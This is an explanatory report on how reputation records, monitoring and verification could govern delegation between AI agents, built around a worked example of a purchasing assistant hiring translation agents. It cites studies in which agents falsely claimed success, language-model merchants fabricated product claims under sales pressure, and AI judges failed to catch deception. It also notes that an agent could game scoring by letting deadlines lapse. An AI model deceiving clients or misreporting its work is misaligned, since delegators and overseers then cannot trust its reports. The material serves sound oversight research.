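Inspecting the result doesn't help if the agent never delivers it. Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to watch for warning signs during the work. Some concern the agent, such as slow progress, overspending, a failed check on a draft, or silence. Others are outside the agent's control, such as a change the delegator makes to the specification or a breakdown in an outside service. The delegator should find the cause before deciding whether to adjust the task, give part of it to another agent, or divide the whole job differently.

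Suppose A promised half of the brochure by Wednesday noon but has delivered nothing. Suppose also that agents that finish successfully miss such a checkpoint 10% of the time, and agents that fail miss it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, A's chance of success falls from 0.86 to 0.51. The assistant owes A its fee either way, and B, which charges €40, still has its usual 0.80 chance of success by Friday. The assistant has three options:

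| Choice | Extra fee | Chance of no good translation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for A | €0 | 49% | €146 |
| Replace A with B | €40 | 20% | €100 |
| Keep A and add B | €40 | 10% | €69 |

Adding B is cheaper than replacing A because stopping A saves no money. This would change if the assistant could cancel A's fee, or if both agents used the same model and were likely to fail together. A good record gives an agent more time when it falls behind. An agent with a score of 0.98, for example, would still have a 0.89 chance of success after missing the checkpoint, so waiting would be the cheapest choice, with an expected cost of €33.

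Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent in the contract before the work starts. Software would transfer the task and the payment to the backup if the first agent failed to prove its progress by a deadline. Without a named backup, the delegator could auction the task again and make the first agent pay any increase in price.

Switching agents also wastes unfinished work, and a task could pass back and forth between two mediocre agents. One failure could trigger many reassignments. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose waiting periods before an agent can bid again, rising fees for frequent switching, and limits on how quickly reputation scores can change.

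### Cancelling access at once

Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" for warnings that suggest an agent is dangerous, not just slow. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly, or software flags suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel the agent's access and any access it has passed on to subcontractors.

A drop in A's score halfway through the brochure would usually come from its work for other clients. A drop also looks more sudden when the record is short, because each failure changes the score more. If the circuit breaker reacts when a score falls by more than 0.1, one failure would cut off B, whose score would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. A would need three failures in a row, which would take it from 0.86 to 0.76. A newcomer could therefore lose access to every client's files after one bad job. Measuring the fall against the standard deviation would reduce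 this difference.

Acting immediately prevents harm if the alarm is right, but interrupts a good agent if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right. The assistant should cancel access without waiting for a person to investigate if:

p × harm during the wait > (1 − p) × cost of stopping a good agent

Suppose stopping a good agent costs €100. If the agent can read the folder of contracts, whose leak would cost €1 million, the assistant should stop it when the probability that it is bad is above 0.01%. If the agent has only product descriptions and could do €200 of harm before someone checks, the threshold is 33%.

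Most alarms may well be false. Suppose outsiders take over one task in 1,000, and the software detects 95% of these takeovers but wrongly flags 2% of the other tasks. Then only about one alarm in 22 is correct. The assistant should still cut off access to the contract folder, but ask a person before stopping work on the product descriptions.

In 2008, World Community Grid's technicians discovered that an automatic check that rejected results immediately was sometimes rejecting correct ones. They changed it to mark such results as inconclusive, so that the server would send out another copy for comparison. An assistant could handle a possible false alarm similarly, suspending an agent's permission to send files or spend money while letting it continue to translate. If the alarm turned out to be false, the agent would have lost little time.

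A faulty task can also make a reliable agent look unreliable. On the message board where ignasi had announced GPUGRID's scheduling change, a volunteer recalled a faulty batch of jobs that made good computers fail within seconds. His own computer had failed two jobs before the project withdrew the batch. He estimated that under the new rules he would need about 28 good results, or roughly nine days, to count as reliable again. If many agents' scores drop at once, the delegator should examine the task before cutting them off.

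Stopping an agent can also cause harm. For example, a purchasing agent might have cancelled the old supply contract but not yet signed the new one. For serious, irreversible tasks, Tomašev and colleagues call for immediately stopping the agent or escalating to a person. Escalation seems better when the agent is between two linked steps, if a person can respond quickly. The assistant could also plan for interruptions by telling the agent to sign the new contract before cancelling the old one.

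### Monitoring an agent that someone else hired

When A passes the contract's technical annexes to C, the assistant may be unable to monitor C. It has no contract with C, A may not want to reveal its supplier, and the agents may use different monitoring software. Tomašev and colleagues also expect each pair of agents to agree on its own level of monitoring, partly because their reputations differ. A might monitor C only lightly because C has a good record, though the assistant would have wanted closer monitoring.

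Under the proposal, A monitors C, then writes and cryptographically signs a summary of C's performance. The summary might state that the annexes are finished, with a quality score of 0.87, and how much computing they took. A sends it to the assistant with its own progress report. As with any signed credential, the signature doesn't guarantee that A checked carefully, and A might also report C's work too favourably to protect its own fee. The assistant therefore has to judge how well A monitors others, which A's translation score doesn't measure.

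Suppose C's annexes are good 80% of the time and A never rejects a good one. The value of A's approval then depends on how many bad annexes it catches:

| Bad annexes that A catches | Chance that an approved annex is good |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Half | 89% |
| 90% | 98% |

A needs a separate record for monitoring, showing how often it approved bad work and rejected good work. To build this record, somebody has to inspect a sample of C's annexes independently and compare the findings with A's reports. The sample should include annexes that A approved, because a delegator that looks only at rejected work will never find the failures A missed.

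Such a record grows slowly, because only bad work shows whether a monitor can catch failures. Out of 20 annexes from C, about four would be bad. If A caught three of them, its Beta score for catching failures would be 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.18. A monitor with excellent subcontractors would have even fewer failures to catch. The assistant could speed this up by asking an outside tester to give A sample annexes with planted errors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify A's monitoring, and such a test could be part of the certification.

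In a longer chain, several agents can approve work that only one of them has checked. Suppose C hires D to draw up a table of measurements, C inspects the table, and A reads C's report without opening the table. The assistant receives a report that two agents have approved, though only C has looked at the work. If C catches half of D's mistakes, A's approval doesn't raise that share. Each report should therefore state whether the agent inspected the work or relied on another agent's report, so the assistant knows whose monitoring record to consult.

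## How does a finished task change the record?

When translation agent A delivers its work, the purchasing assistant checks whether the translation meets the specification. Tomašev and colleagues make both A's payment and the update to its record depend on this check. If the translation passes, the assistant signs a receipt stating that A completed this task, on this date, to this specification. The receipt releases A's fee from escrow in a smart contract. It also goes into a permanent log of A's work, where anyone recalculating A's score can include the new result.

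In this scheme, an agent receives a receipt only when it completes a task successfully. An agent that succeeded at 18 of 20 tasks would have the same number of receipts as one that succeeded at 18 of 40, so someone other than the agent has to log the failures too.

### Who checks the work

The delegator can check the work itself if it has the skills, tools and access. This suits work that can be clearly tested, such as code or a table of amounts. The assistant can compare every price and date in the translation with the German original, but it may be unable to judge a liability clause. It could pay a third party, such as a bilingual lawyer, to check that clause.

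A cryptographic proof suits calculations because it shows that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input, without revealing private data. It can't show that a translation is good. In principle, it could show that A's operator used the promised model, though such proofs take extra time and computing power.

The assistant could also ask several agents to judge the work and split a reward among those in the majority. Tomašev and colleagues think this could make language models' checks of complex tasks more robust. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all run the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the reviewers are rewarded even when they agree on a wrong answer.

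Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to decide how to check a task before handing it over, and to keep dividing the task until each part can be checked with an available method. For example, software could check the contract's dates and amounts, so the lawyer would only have to check the clauses. But some errors appear only in the whole text, such as a legal term that A translates one way in clause 3 and another in clause 12.

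### What one entry contains

Hori (2026), in *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)*, proposes a format for recording each delegation. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an informational draft by one person, dated May 2026 and valid until early November 2026, and it reports no tests. If A translated a brochure badly, the entry might look like this:

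| Field | Example | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | A unique code | Yes |
| Delegator | The purchasing assistant | Yes |
| Delegatee | Agent A | Yes |
| Time of delegation | 5 October 2026, 09:00 | Yes |
| Status | Failure (the alternatives are success, partial and timeout) | Yes |
| Task category and description | Translation; German brochure into English | No |
| Quality score | 0.40 | No |
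| Response time | 7,200,000 milliseconds | No |
| Verifier and time of check | The purchasing assistant, 5 October 2026, 15:00 | No |
| Context hash | A digital fingerprint of the context | No |
| Signature | The delegator's | Recommended |

Delegators need some of the optional fields. They need the task category to calculate a separate score for translation, for example, and the verifier field to tell who judged the work. The format has no field for the agent's model version, the value of the task, or how thorough the check was. In Hori's example, a travel-planning agent verifies a hotel booking one second after delegating it, and the record has no field to show how carefully it checked.

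Hori gives 1 point for a success, 0.5 for a partial success, −0.2 for a timeout and −0.5 for a failure. The points lose half their value every 90 days. An agent's score with a delegator is the sum of its points from that delegator's tasks. An agent with 20 recent successes and 20 recent failures for the same delegator would score 10, while translation agent B, with three successes and no failures, would score 3. An agent that expects to fail loses fewer points if it lets the deadline pass than if it records a failure.

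The system then ranks agents in roughly the way PageRank ranks web pages, so delegations from highly ranked agents count for more. It rescales the scores so that the highest-ranked agent gets 1 and the lowest-ranked gets 0. The assistant therefore can't use this score as a chance of success when it calculates expected costs, and A's score could fall only because another agent improved. B would have no published score, because the system requires at least 10 records.

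### How much one failure should count

A has succeeded at 24 of 26 tasks, and one more failure would lower its score from 0.893 to 0.862, back below the inspection threshold of 0.889. For an agent with 240 successes in 260 tasks, one more failure would lower the score only from 0.920 to 0.916. If that agent's operator switched to a worse model that succeeds 70% of the time, the agent would on average have to attempt 43 more tasks, and fail about 13 of them, before its score fell below 0.889.

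The score reacts slowly because the Beta rule assumes that an agent's chance of success never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) explains. Jøsang and Ismail therefore included a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. After each task, the rule shrinks the old counts before it adds the new result:

successes = λ × old successes + 1 if the task succeeded

failures = λ × old failures + 1 if the task failed

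These counts then go into the usual Beta formula. If λ is 1, the rule forgets nothing, and if λ is 0, only the latest result counts. In between, the counts can never add up to more than 1 / (1 − λ) tasks. For the agent with 260 tasks, assuming that its failures were evenly spread, different values of λ give these results:

| λ | Score before a failure | Score after a failure | Tasks until the average score falls below 0.889, if the success rate drops to 70% | Random variation in the score (standard deviation) |
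|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.916 | 43 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.904 | 12 | 0.020 |
| 0.97 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 2 | 0.031 |

A lower λ makes the score respond sooner to a real decline but also more strongly to bad luck. With λ at 0.97, one unlucky failure would put this agent back under inspection. Forgetting also caps the score at 0.972 for this λ, even for a flawless agent. The assistant would therefore always inspect a €2,000 contract, since skipping inspection there requires a score of 0.983.

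If every entry included the model version, the assistant could keep λ close to 1 until the version changed. It would need a lower λ only to catch changes that operators don't disclose.

Jøsang and Ismail's rule discounts older results with each new task, whereas Hori's discounts them as time passes. Discounting by time makes sense if an agent can change while it is idle, but it also lets an agent with a bad record improve its score by waiting.

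### Disputes and late discoveries

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent deposit a stake before it starts, and that the task count as a success unless the delegator challenges it within an agreed period. To challenge it, the delegator must post a bond of the same size. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the smart contract pays out or confiscates the money accordingly.

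Under this rule, a task counts as a success if nobody looks at it. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its clients notice only half of its failures before the deadline, its record will show a 90% success rate. The bond also discourages small complaints. If the assistant would recover a €60 fee by winning but lose a €60 bond by losing, it should challenge only if it is more likely than not to win, even ignoring the time a challenge takes.

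If a mistake comes to light after the deadline, Tomašev and colleagues would still correct the agent's reputation, so that the agent has a reason to fix the error. The correction should replace the original result. If agent A's score is 25/28 and one of its successes turns out to be a failure, the score becomes 24/28, or 0.857. Adding a new failure while keeping the false success would count one job twice and give a score of 25/29, or 0.862.

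Hori defines delegation records as immutable and gives them no field for referring to an earlier record, so there is no obvious way to make this correction. A new entry that cancels the old one would preserve the history, but A would still have its signed receipt, so delegators would have to check for cancellations.

Giving older results less weight also weakens corrections that arrive late. Suppose a customer finds a mistranslated liability clause a year after the task. If the correction keeps the task's date, Hori's 90-day half-life reduces its weight to about 6% of a new result's. An agent whose mistakes take a year to surface would lose almost no reputation. For contracts, the half-life should be longer than the time serious errors usually take to appear.

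### Whose failure is it?

Suppose A passes the contract's technical annexes to agent C, which gets the measurements wrong. A approves C's work, and the assistant rejects the whole translation. Since A remains accountable for the whole job, the assistant recovers its loss from A, and A can then make a claim against C under the agreement between them. But Tomašev and colleagues don't specify how much reputation each agent should lose.

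Recording a full failure for A is reasonable if the record measures the service the assistant bought, which included choosing and checking C. But it would mislead a client who forbids subcontracting and cares only about how well A translates. The record would be more useful if it showed separately that the job failed, that A translated its own clauses well, and that A approved bad annexes.

C's record should show a failure as well, but A may be the only one who can report it. Hori's format would put the assistant's delegation to A and A's delegation to C in separate records with no field to link them, so a later delegator couldn't tell that the two failures came from the same mistake.

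Finding the cause of a failure is harder when many agents have worked on a task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the agent and step that caused each failure. Their best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Using it to update reputations would put nearly half the failures on the wrong agent's record. Newer methods may do better, and *RecordRoute* (2026) cites more than a dozen other papers on the problem.

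The delegator may be at fault. If the assistant sends an outdated version of the contract, A can translate it perfectly and still deliver something useless. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to ask for clarification when a request needs it, and they want market audits to distinguish an agent's mistakes from malicious instructions. They don't explain who would carry out these audits or how to treat careless instructions. These omissions matter because the delegator often writes the entry and has a reason to blame the agent. Keeping a copy of the specification would let a panel compare what the assistant requested with what it received.

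An agent can also lose reputation by refusing a harmful task. Suppose the assistant's owner asks A to translate a letter that impersonates the supplier's bank. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to reject such requests where appropriate, but they don't say how the record should treat a refusal. Hori's format has no status for refusals, and the closest one, "failure", would lower A's Beta score from 0.893 to 0.862. Translating the letter would raise the score to 0.897.

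Leaving refusals out of the record would protect A, but any agent could then protect its score by refusing whatever looked difficult. Recording refusals under a separate status, with the agent's reason attached, would avoid both problems if someone reviewed the reasons. But an agent can't refuse a harmful task if it doesn't recognise the harm. Tomašev and colleagues note that a malicious client can split a harmful project into parts that each look innocent, so it would be unfair to penalise an agent for completing one of them.

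### When people rate too generously

Human raters often give better ratings than they think the work deserves, even when they don't mean to deceive anyone. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that employers' average rating of workers in a large online freelance market rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

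Some of this increase could reflect better work, so the researchers compared the stars with employers' written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Using a model that predicted the stars from the text, the researchers estimated that inflation caused more than half of the increase over six years. In the version published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues attribute "much" of the increase to inflation and report that ratings also rose in four other markets.

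The market also asked employers for private feedback. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. After ten months, the market began to publish averages of the private ratings, grouped so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. The private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that the employers didn't want to harm the workers' prospects. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more harm, which makes employers even less willing to give them.

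Generous ratings can still be useful to a delegator that knows how to interpret them. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with over 95% likelihood. The Beta rule counts every recorded success as a real one, without adjusting for generous ratings.

### When AI models do the rating

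AI judges are often too generous as well, even though an AI delegator may have no sympathy for the agent it rates. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Suppose a judge accepts exactly 96% of good work and rejects exactly 25% of bad work. The success rate that it records is:

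recorded rate = 0.96 × true rate + 0.75 × (1 − true rate)

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks would have a recorded success rate of 94%, and one that succeeds on 60% would have a recorded rate of 88%, so the judge's errors would shrink a gap of 30 percentage points to about 6. A delegator that knew the judge's error rates could calculate the true rate from the recorded one, but for the better agent it would need about 14 times as many tasks to estimate that rate as precisely as with a perfect judge.

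Adding judges helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four models judged it invalid raised this to 30.9%. Jain and colleagues got better results by estimating each judge's error rates from human ratings of five models' feedback. Their estimates of how often a model's feedback was valid were then off by at most 1.2%. The judge models are now old, and the study covers only one kind of task.

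*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that nearly half of the customer-service agents that failed airline and retail tasks had claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that never happened. Five AI judges did little better than chance at spotting these false claims, because they tended to accept confident closing messages as true. Their best result was 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the wording of past cases reached 0.83.

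In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of the failures included a false claim. Telecom was the only setting with such a check, so other factors may also have contributed to the low rate. Still, it makes sense for a delegator to verify the result before recording a success, for example by checking that a refund has reached the bank account.

A judge may also notice a problem that its scoring categories don't cover. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automated check passed every conversation. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote notes about possible bugs in 125. It could score only intent, personalisation and "brand voice", so it filed almost all the problems with shopping carts and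 order confirmations under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail decision didn't use these scores. An agent's record could lose information in the same way if it allowed only success or failure.

Some models are more lenient judges than others. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, reports that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did not. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) finds that small models asked for a true-or-false verdict tend to answer "true", meaning compliant. The assistant should therefore test its chosen judge on work that people have already checked, including plenty of bad work.

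### A shared record written by AI judges

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a public system that combines AI judges with rapid forgetting. Agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before they use it, and rate it afterwards. An add-on for Claude Code can automate the rating by showing a small language model the request and part of the result. The model then gives a score from 0 to 1. A rater can give a rating less weight when the evidence is weaker, such as a weight of 0.5 for inspecting a tool without using it.

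Cairn calculates a Beta score from these ratings but halves the weight of old evidence every three days. It then moves the score towards 0.5 if there is little evidence left. With n as the remaining weight of evidence:

confidence = n / (n + 3)

final score = confidence × Beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

If A's 18 successes and 2 failures were all new, its final score would be 0.82. After 12 days without work, the score would be 0.55, and A's confidence would be below the 0.3 that Cairn requires to recommend an agent. Fast decay suits web services, which can break overnight, but a translator that gets two contracts a year would always look like a newcomer. Delegators should look up the score again before each task, because a saved copy doesn't decay.

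Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations. For agents that answered correctly with a fixed probability, the final scores differed from the true success rates by 0.017 on average. The system detected 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then started to give wrong answers. It remained accurate only while most raters were honest. It failed to identify bad agents when delegators used only agents above a minimum score, because low-scoring agents then received no new ratings. The simulations did not test the AI judges, since honest raters always knew whether an answer was correct.

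To test an AI judge, Chard and colleagues had it rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It gave 73% of the agents an average above 0.65 and about 10% an average below 0.35. These averages had almost no correlation with upvotes, which the researchers take as a sign that upvotes measure popularity, not trustworthiness. A second model's scores for 3,306 of the comments had a correlation of 0.85 with the first model's, although the two disagreed more about mediocre comments. The researchers report no comparison with human ratings, so both judges could have been too generous in the same way. A comment is also much easier to judge than a contract translation, where the assistant would have to read two languages to find the mistake.

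## How do the stages feed back into one another?

A delegator uses an agent's record to make decisions, and those decisions determine which results enter the record next. For example, if the purchasing assistant stops checking translation agent A's work, A's later mistakes never enter its record. A wrong score can therefore persist or get worse.

### Good scores hide later failures

Agent A has succeeded at 24 of 26 tasks, so its score is 0.893, just above the point at which inspecting its brochures stops being worthwhile. Suppose the assistant still inspects one brochure in ten at random, and the reviewer catches 90% of failures. A's operator then switches to a cheaper model that fails 30% of the time.

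The assistant now catches a failure in 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 2.7%, of tasks. It catches its first failure after about 37 tasks on average, compared with about 4 if it inspected every task. It pays for about 4 inspections either way, because each inspection has a 27% chance of finding a failure. But when it inspects only one task in ten, it misses about ten bad brochures before the first catch, at a cost of €300 each.

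The effect on A's record depends on how the assistant logs the tasks that nobody inspected:

| Uninspected tasks | Failure rate among new entries | A's average score after 100 more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Logged as successes | 2.7% | 0.955 |
| Left out | 27% | 0.850 |

If uninspected tasks count as successes, A's score rises while its work gets worse. If the assistant first catches a failure at the 37th task, A's score is still 0.938, well above the inspection threshold of 0.889, so the problem continues. If only inspected tasks count, the first caught failure usually lowers the score below the threshold, and the assistant goes back to inspecting everything.

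The dispute rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose would inflate A's score in this way, because unchallenged tasks count as successes. A delegator could keep the deadline for releasing the payment but give the agent no reputation credit for unchecked work. In this example, the record would then grow a tenth as fast. The assistant would also have to choose at random which tasks to inspect. If it inspected only brochures that looked suspicious, the recorded failure rate would be too high.

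Leaving out unchecked work is no help if the assistant stops checking altogether, so it also needs a minimum share of random inspections. To work out that minimum, it can use the fact that an agent's failures before the first catch average 1 / (catch rate × share inspected), however bad the agent has become. A worse agent fails more often, but the assistant also catches it sooner. The share that minimises the combined cost of inspections and hidden failures is:

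share to inspect = √[ loss / (catch rate × tasks between declines × net cost of an inspection) ]

The net cost is the reviewer's fee minus the average loss that an inspection prevents while the agent is still good. For an agent with a score of 0.99, that is €27.30. The assistant should inspect about 16% of such an agent's work if the agent gets worse about once every 500 brochures, and about 35% if it gets worse once every 100. The formula assumes that the assistant acts on the first failure it catches. Some of those failures will be bad luck, so the assistant should check a few more tasks before replacing the agent.

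### Work piles up on the best-ranked agents

Choosing agents by score makes the monitoring problem worse. Suppose the assistant gives agent A 80 of its next 100 brochures and agent B the other 20, then inspects a tenth of A's and all of B's. It has 8 checked results for A and 20 for B, although A did four times as much work.

New results correct scores that are too high more reliably than scores that are too low, unless delegators give some trial jobs to low-ranked agents. An overrated agent keeps getting work, so its score eventually falls to the right level, but an agent that nobody hires produces no results that could raise its score. For example, suppose a translator succeeds 95% of the time and has B's record of three successes. It has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of its next two jobs, and a failure on either would take its score below the 0.75 that the assistant requires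 for a contract. The assistant would then stop hiring the translator, which would have no chance to show that the failure was unusual.

Popularity can also make a good agent perform worse. Yu (2016) objects in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* that most trust models assume an agent can handle any number of requests without delay. He simulated 1,000 clients and 200 agents with limited capacity. Half the agents gave correct results 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. At each step, every client needed one task done within three steps. Clients chose an agent at random 15% of the time and otherwise chose the agent with the highest score they knew of. They calculated scores with the Beta rule and counted late results as failures.

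The reliable agents always had a true success rate of 0.9, but the five that Yu tracked had an average reputation of 0.53. Each agent went through the same cycle. A few clients discovered it and gave it good ratings, more clients arrived, its queue grew, and late results ruined its reputation. The clients then left, the agent cleared its queue, and the cycle began again. In a later simulation, one reliable agent reached a score of about 0.8 within 15 steps. It then spent about 250 steps working through the backlog, while its score fell to about 0.1.

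Yu describes this as a congestion game, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others make the same choice, as when commuters crowd onto the same train. Each client sensibly chooses the best agent it knows, but together the clients overload that agent. The agent's score then depends on its clients' choices as well as its own work.

His first remedy, SWORD, uses a central broker to assign tasks. The broker gives each worker a desirability score:

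desirability = target queue − current queue − V × [(1 − reputation) × value + cost]

target queue = N × capacity + V × value × best recent reputation

The value is what a successful task is worth, the cost is that of assigning a task, and the operator sets the weights N and V. The broker gives tasks first to the workers with the highest desirability and gives none to workers whose desirability is zero or negative.

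Suppose A and B can each finish five jobs a day and their current scores are also their best. With Yu's settings (N = 1, V = 2, value = 1, cost = 0.2), A's desirability is 6.05 and B's is 5.80 when both queues are empty. One job waiting at A lowers A's desirability to 5.05, so the next job goes to B. If V were 20, it would take three waiting jobs to put B ahead. A higher V gives reputation more weight relative to queue length, and Yu found that setting it too high brought the crowding back.

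He tested SWORD in a simulation based on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with 1,000 workers and 50 clients. The table shows how many tasks each of the most reliable workers received over 1,000 steps, when a quarter of the workers were of this type:

| How tasks were assigned | Average per reliable worker | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1,852 | 42 |
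| By Beta score | 520 | 123 |
| By reputation, with exploration based on how well the client knew the workers | 784 | 1,662 |
| By reputation, with exploration based on how much conditions had changed | 807 | 1,831 |
| SWORD | 4,935 | 228 |

These workers could finish at most 5,000 tasks each, so SWORD used nearly all of their capacity. It also produced the most value overall. First come, first served ranked second, ahead of the three other methods that used reputation. Those three methods got better work per task, but their clients sent too many tasks to a few workers, and far fewer tasks were finished on time.

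Yu's alternative for markets without a broker, DRAFT, lets each agent limit its own workload. An agent accepts a new task only if this number is positive:

availability = V × reputation × value − tasks already waiting

With V at 10 and a task value of 1, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 stops accepting work when nine tasks are waiting. In Yu's simulation, when agents accepted every request, only 24% of the tasks they completed were on time. With DRAFT, agents finished all accepted tasks on time, and their reputations were much steadier. The on-time rate doesn't include the time clients lost when agents turned them away and they had to ask again.

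Yu says it is generally fair to assume that software agents selling digital services have unlimited capacity, but not when people do the work. A's operator could run more copies of A to meet demand, so crowding may cause fewer delays among AI agents than in his simulations. But operators can still face spending limits or shortages of computing power. Recording lateness separately from quality would at least keep delays caused by high demand from counting against the quality of a translator's work.

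### Does an AI agent behave better with a reputation to lose?

The threat of losing future earnings can improve an agent's behaviour only if the agent or its operator connects the loss with what the agent did.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with language models acting as merchants. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then wrote a listing. Buyers preferred listings with more desirable attributes. The study counted an added attribute as fabricated if the product's full catalogue record did not support it.

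Under competitive pressure, the models had fabrication rates of 63 to 80% even when told to list only genuine attributes. The researchers tried six wordings of this instruction. Only one helped much, a warning that false claims would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty, and it worked on only two of the four models. Under pressure to win at all costs, the warning reduced the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 81% and 72%.

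The prompts were harsh. One made beating competitors the merchant's only objective, and another included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product differed from its rivals'. The high fabrication rates are therefore better evidence that a sales instruction can override an honesty instruction than of how often AI merchants would normally lie.

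### A penalty that grows with reputation

A marketplace usually can't check whether every product is really waterproof, but it can count complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty called CARP that uses only the complaint rate and the merchant's current reputation:

penalty = c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

new reputation = r + ρ(1 − r) − penalty

The marketplace keeps reputation, r, between 0 and 1 when it updates the value. D is the complaint rate, c sets the basic severity, and ρ is how fast reputation recovers. Customers see merchants with higher reputations more often and buy more from them.

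The allowance τ keeps mistaken complaints from repeatedly lowering an honest merchant's reputation. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the marketplace doesn't penalize complaint rates up to about 7.5%.

The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for merchants with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted merchants less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. They calculate λ from this fall in scrutiny:

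λ = (chance of a complaint at reputation 0 / chance of a complaint at reputation 1) − 1

Their value of about 3.6 means that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. As an illustration, suppose those chances are 92% and 20%, and each merchant misleads half of its buyers:

| Reputation | Complaint rate | Rate above the allowance | Severity factor | Penalty |
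|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41c |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.23c |

Without the severity factor, the trusted merchant's penalty would be only 0.05c. The factor makes up for much of the missing scrutiny, but it has no effect on complaint rates below the allowance. With these numbers, a merchant with no reputation could mislead about 3% of its buyers without a penalty, and one with a perfect reputation about 17%.

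The researchers did not measure the fall in scrutiny, because a marketplace can't estimate it from complaints alone without knowing who was misled. The purchasing assistant, by contrast, sets its own inspection rate, so it knows exactly how much its scrutiny has fallen and can correct for it.

Honest merchants kept all of their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under a Beta reputation rule and 91% under a flat penalty. CARP also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants with all four models. Every merchant in these comparisons had SPARC, a separate tool that helps merchants learn from a loss of reputation.

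### The penalty alone changed little

SPARC adds a short note to the merchant's instructions after its reputation has fallen. The note says that reputation and sales fell after the merchant's last change to its listing, and tells it to undo that change. It never mentions honesty. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the note, Yang and colleagues compared four groups:

| Penalty for complaints | Note | Fabrication |
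|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point for comparison |
| No | General advice to review the listing | Almost unchanged |
| Yes | General advice to review the listing | Almost the same as with no penalty |
| Yes | SPARC | Much lower |

Fabrication was lower when SPARC stayed in the instructions after the first fall in reputation than with general advice and no penalty. The difference was 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and 17 and 34 points for the other two. When the note appeared only in the round after a fall, merchants started fabricating again once their reputations recovered.

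Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But the merchants could also have removed the false claim because they were following instructions, since the note included the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round" and no group received this note without a penalty. The experiment does show that a falling reputation had little effect until the merchant's instructions explained what to do about it.

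Explaining the rule in advance was not enough either. When every prompt said that unsupported claims would lead to complaints and lost sales, fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6 to 31% with SPARC. An operator that wants its agent to learn from a bad reputation therefore needs to tell the agent when its score has fallen and what it did beforehand. Even if the operator doesn't, the penalty can still protect buyers, because a merchant that keeps lying makes fewer sales.

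The results come from five or six rounds of a simulated market, using models that are now old. Product listings are also simpler than most delegated tasks. A merchant can delete a false claim as soon as sales drop, but if A loses reputation over a contract it translated a year ago, its operator may not be able to tell which of many changes caused the mistake.

### Other experiments on reputation among language models

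*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that sellers using GPT-4o exploited a market that relied on reputation alone. Each seller chose a product's real quality and its advertised quality separately. Buyers, also using GPT-4o, saw the seller's past ratings but discovered the real quality only after buying. New ratings appeared after a delay, so a seller could cheat before its reputation suffered.

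The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a stake. If the claim was challenged and proved false, the buyer received the stake minus a fixed fee for the challenge. This reduced deception. A stake makes cheating expensive on the current sale, even for a seller who doesn't plan to make later ones and so has little reason to care about a bad rating. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the market.

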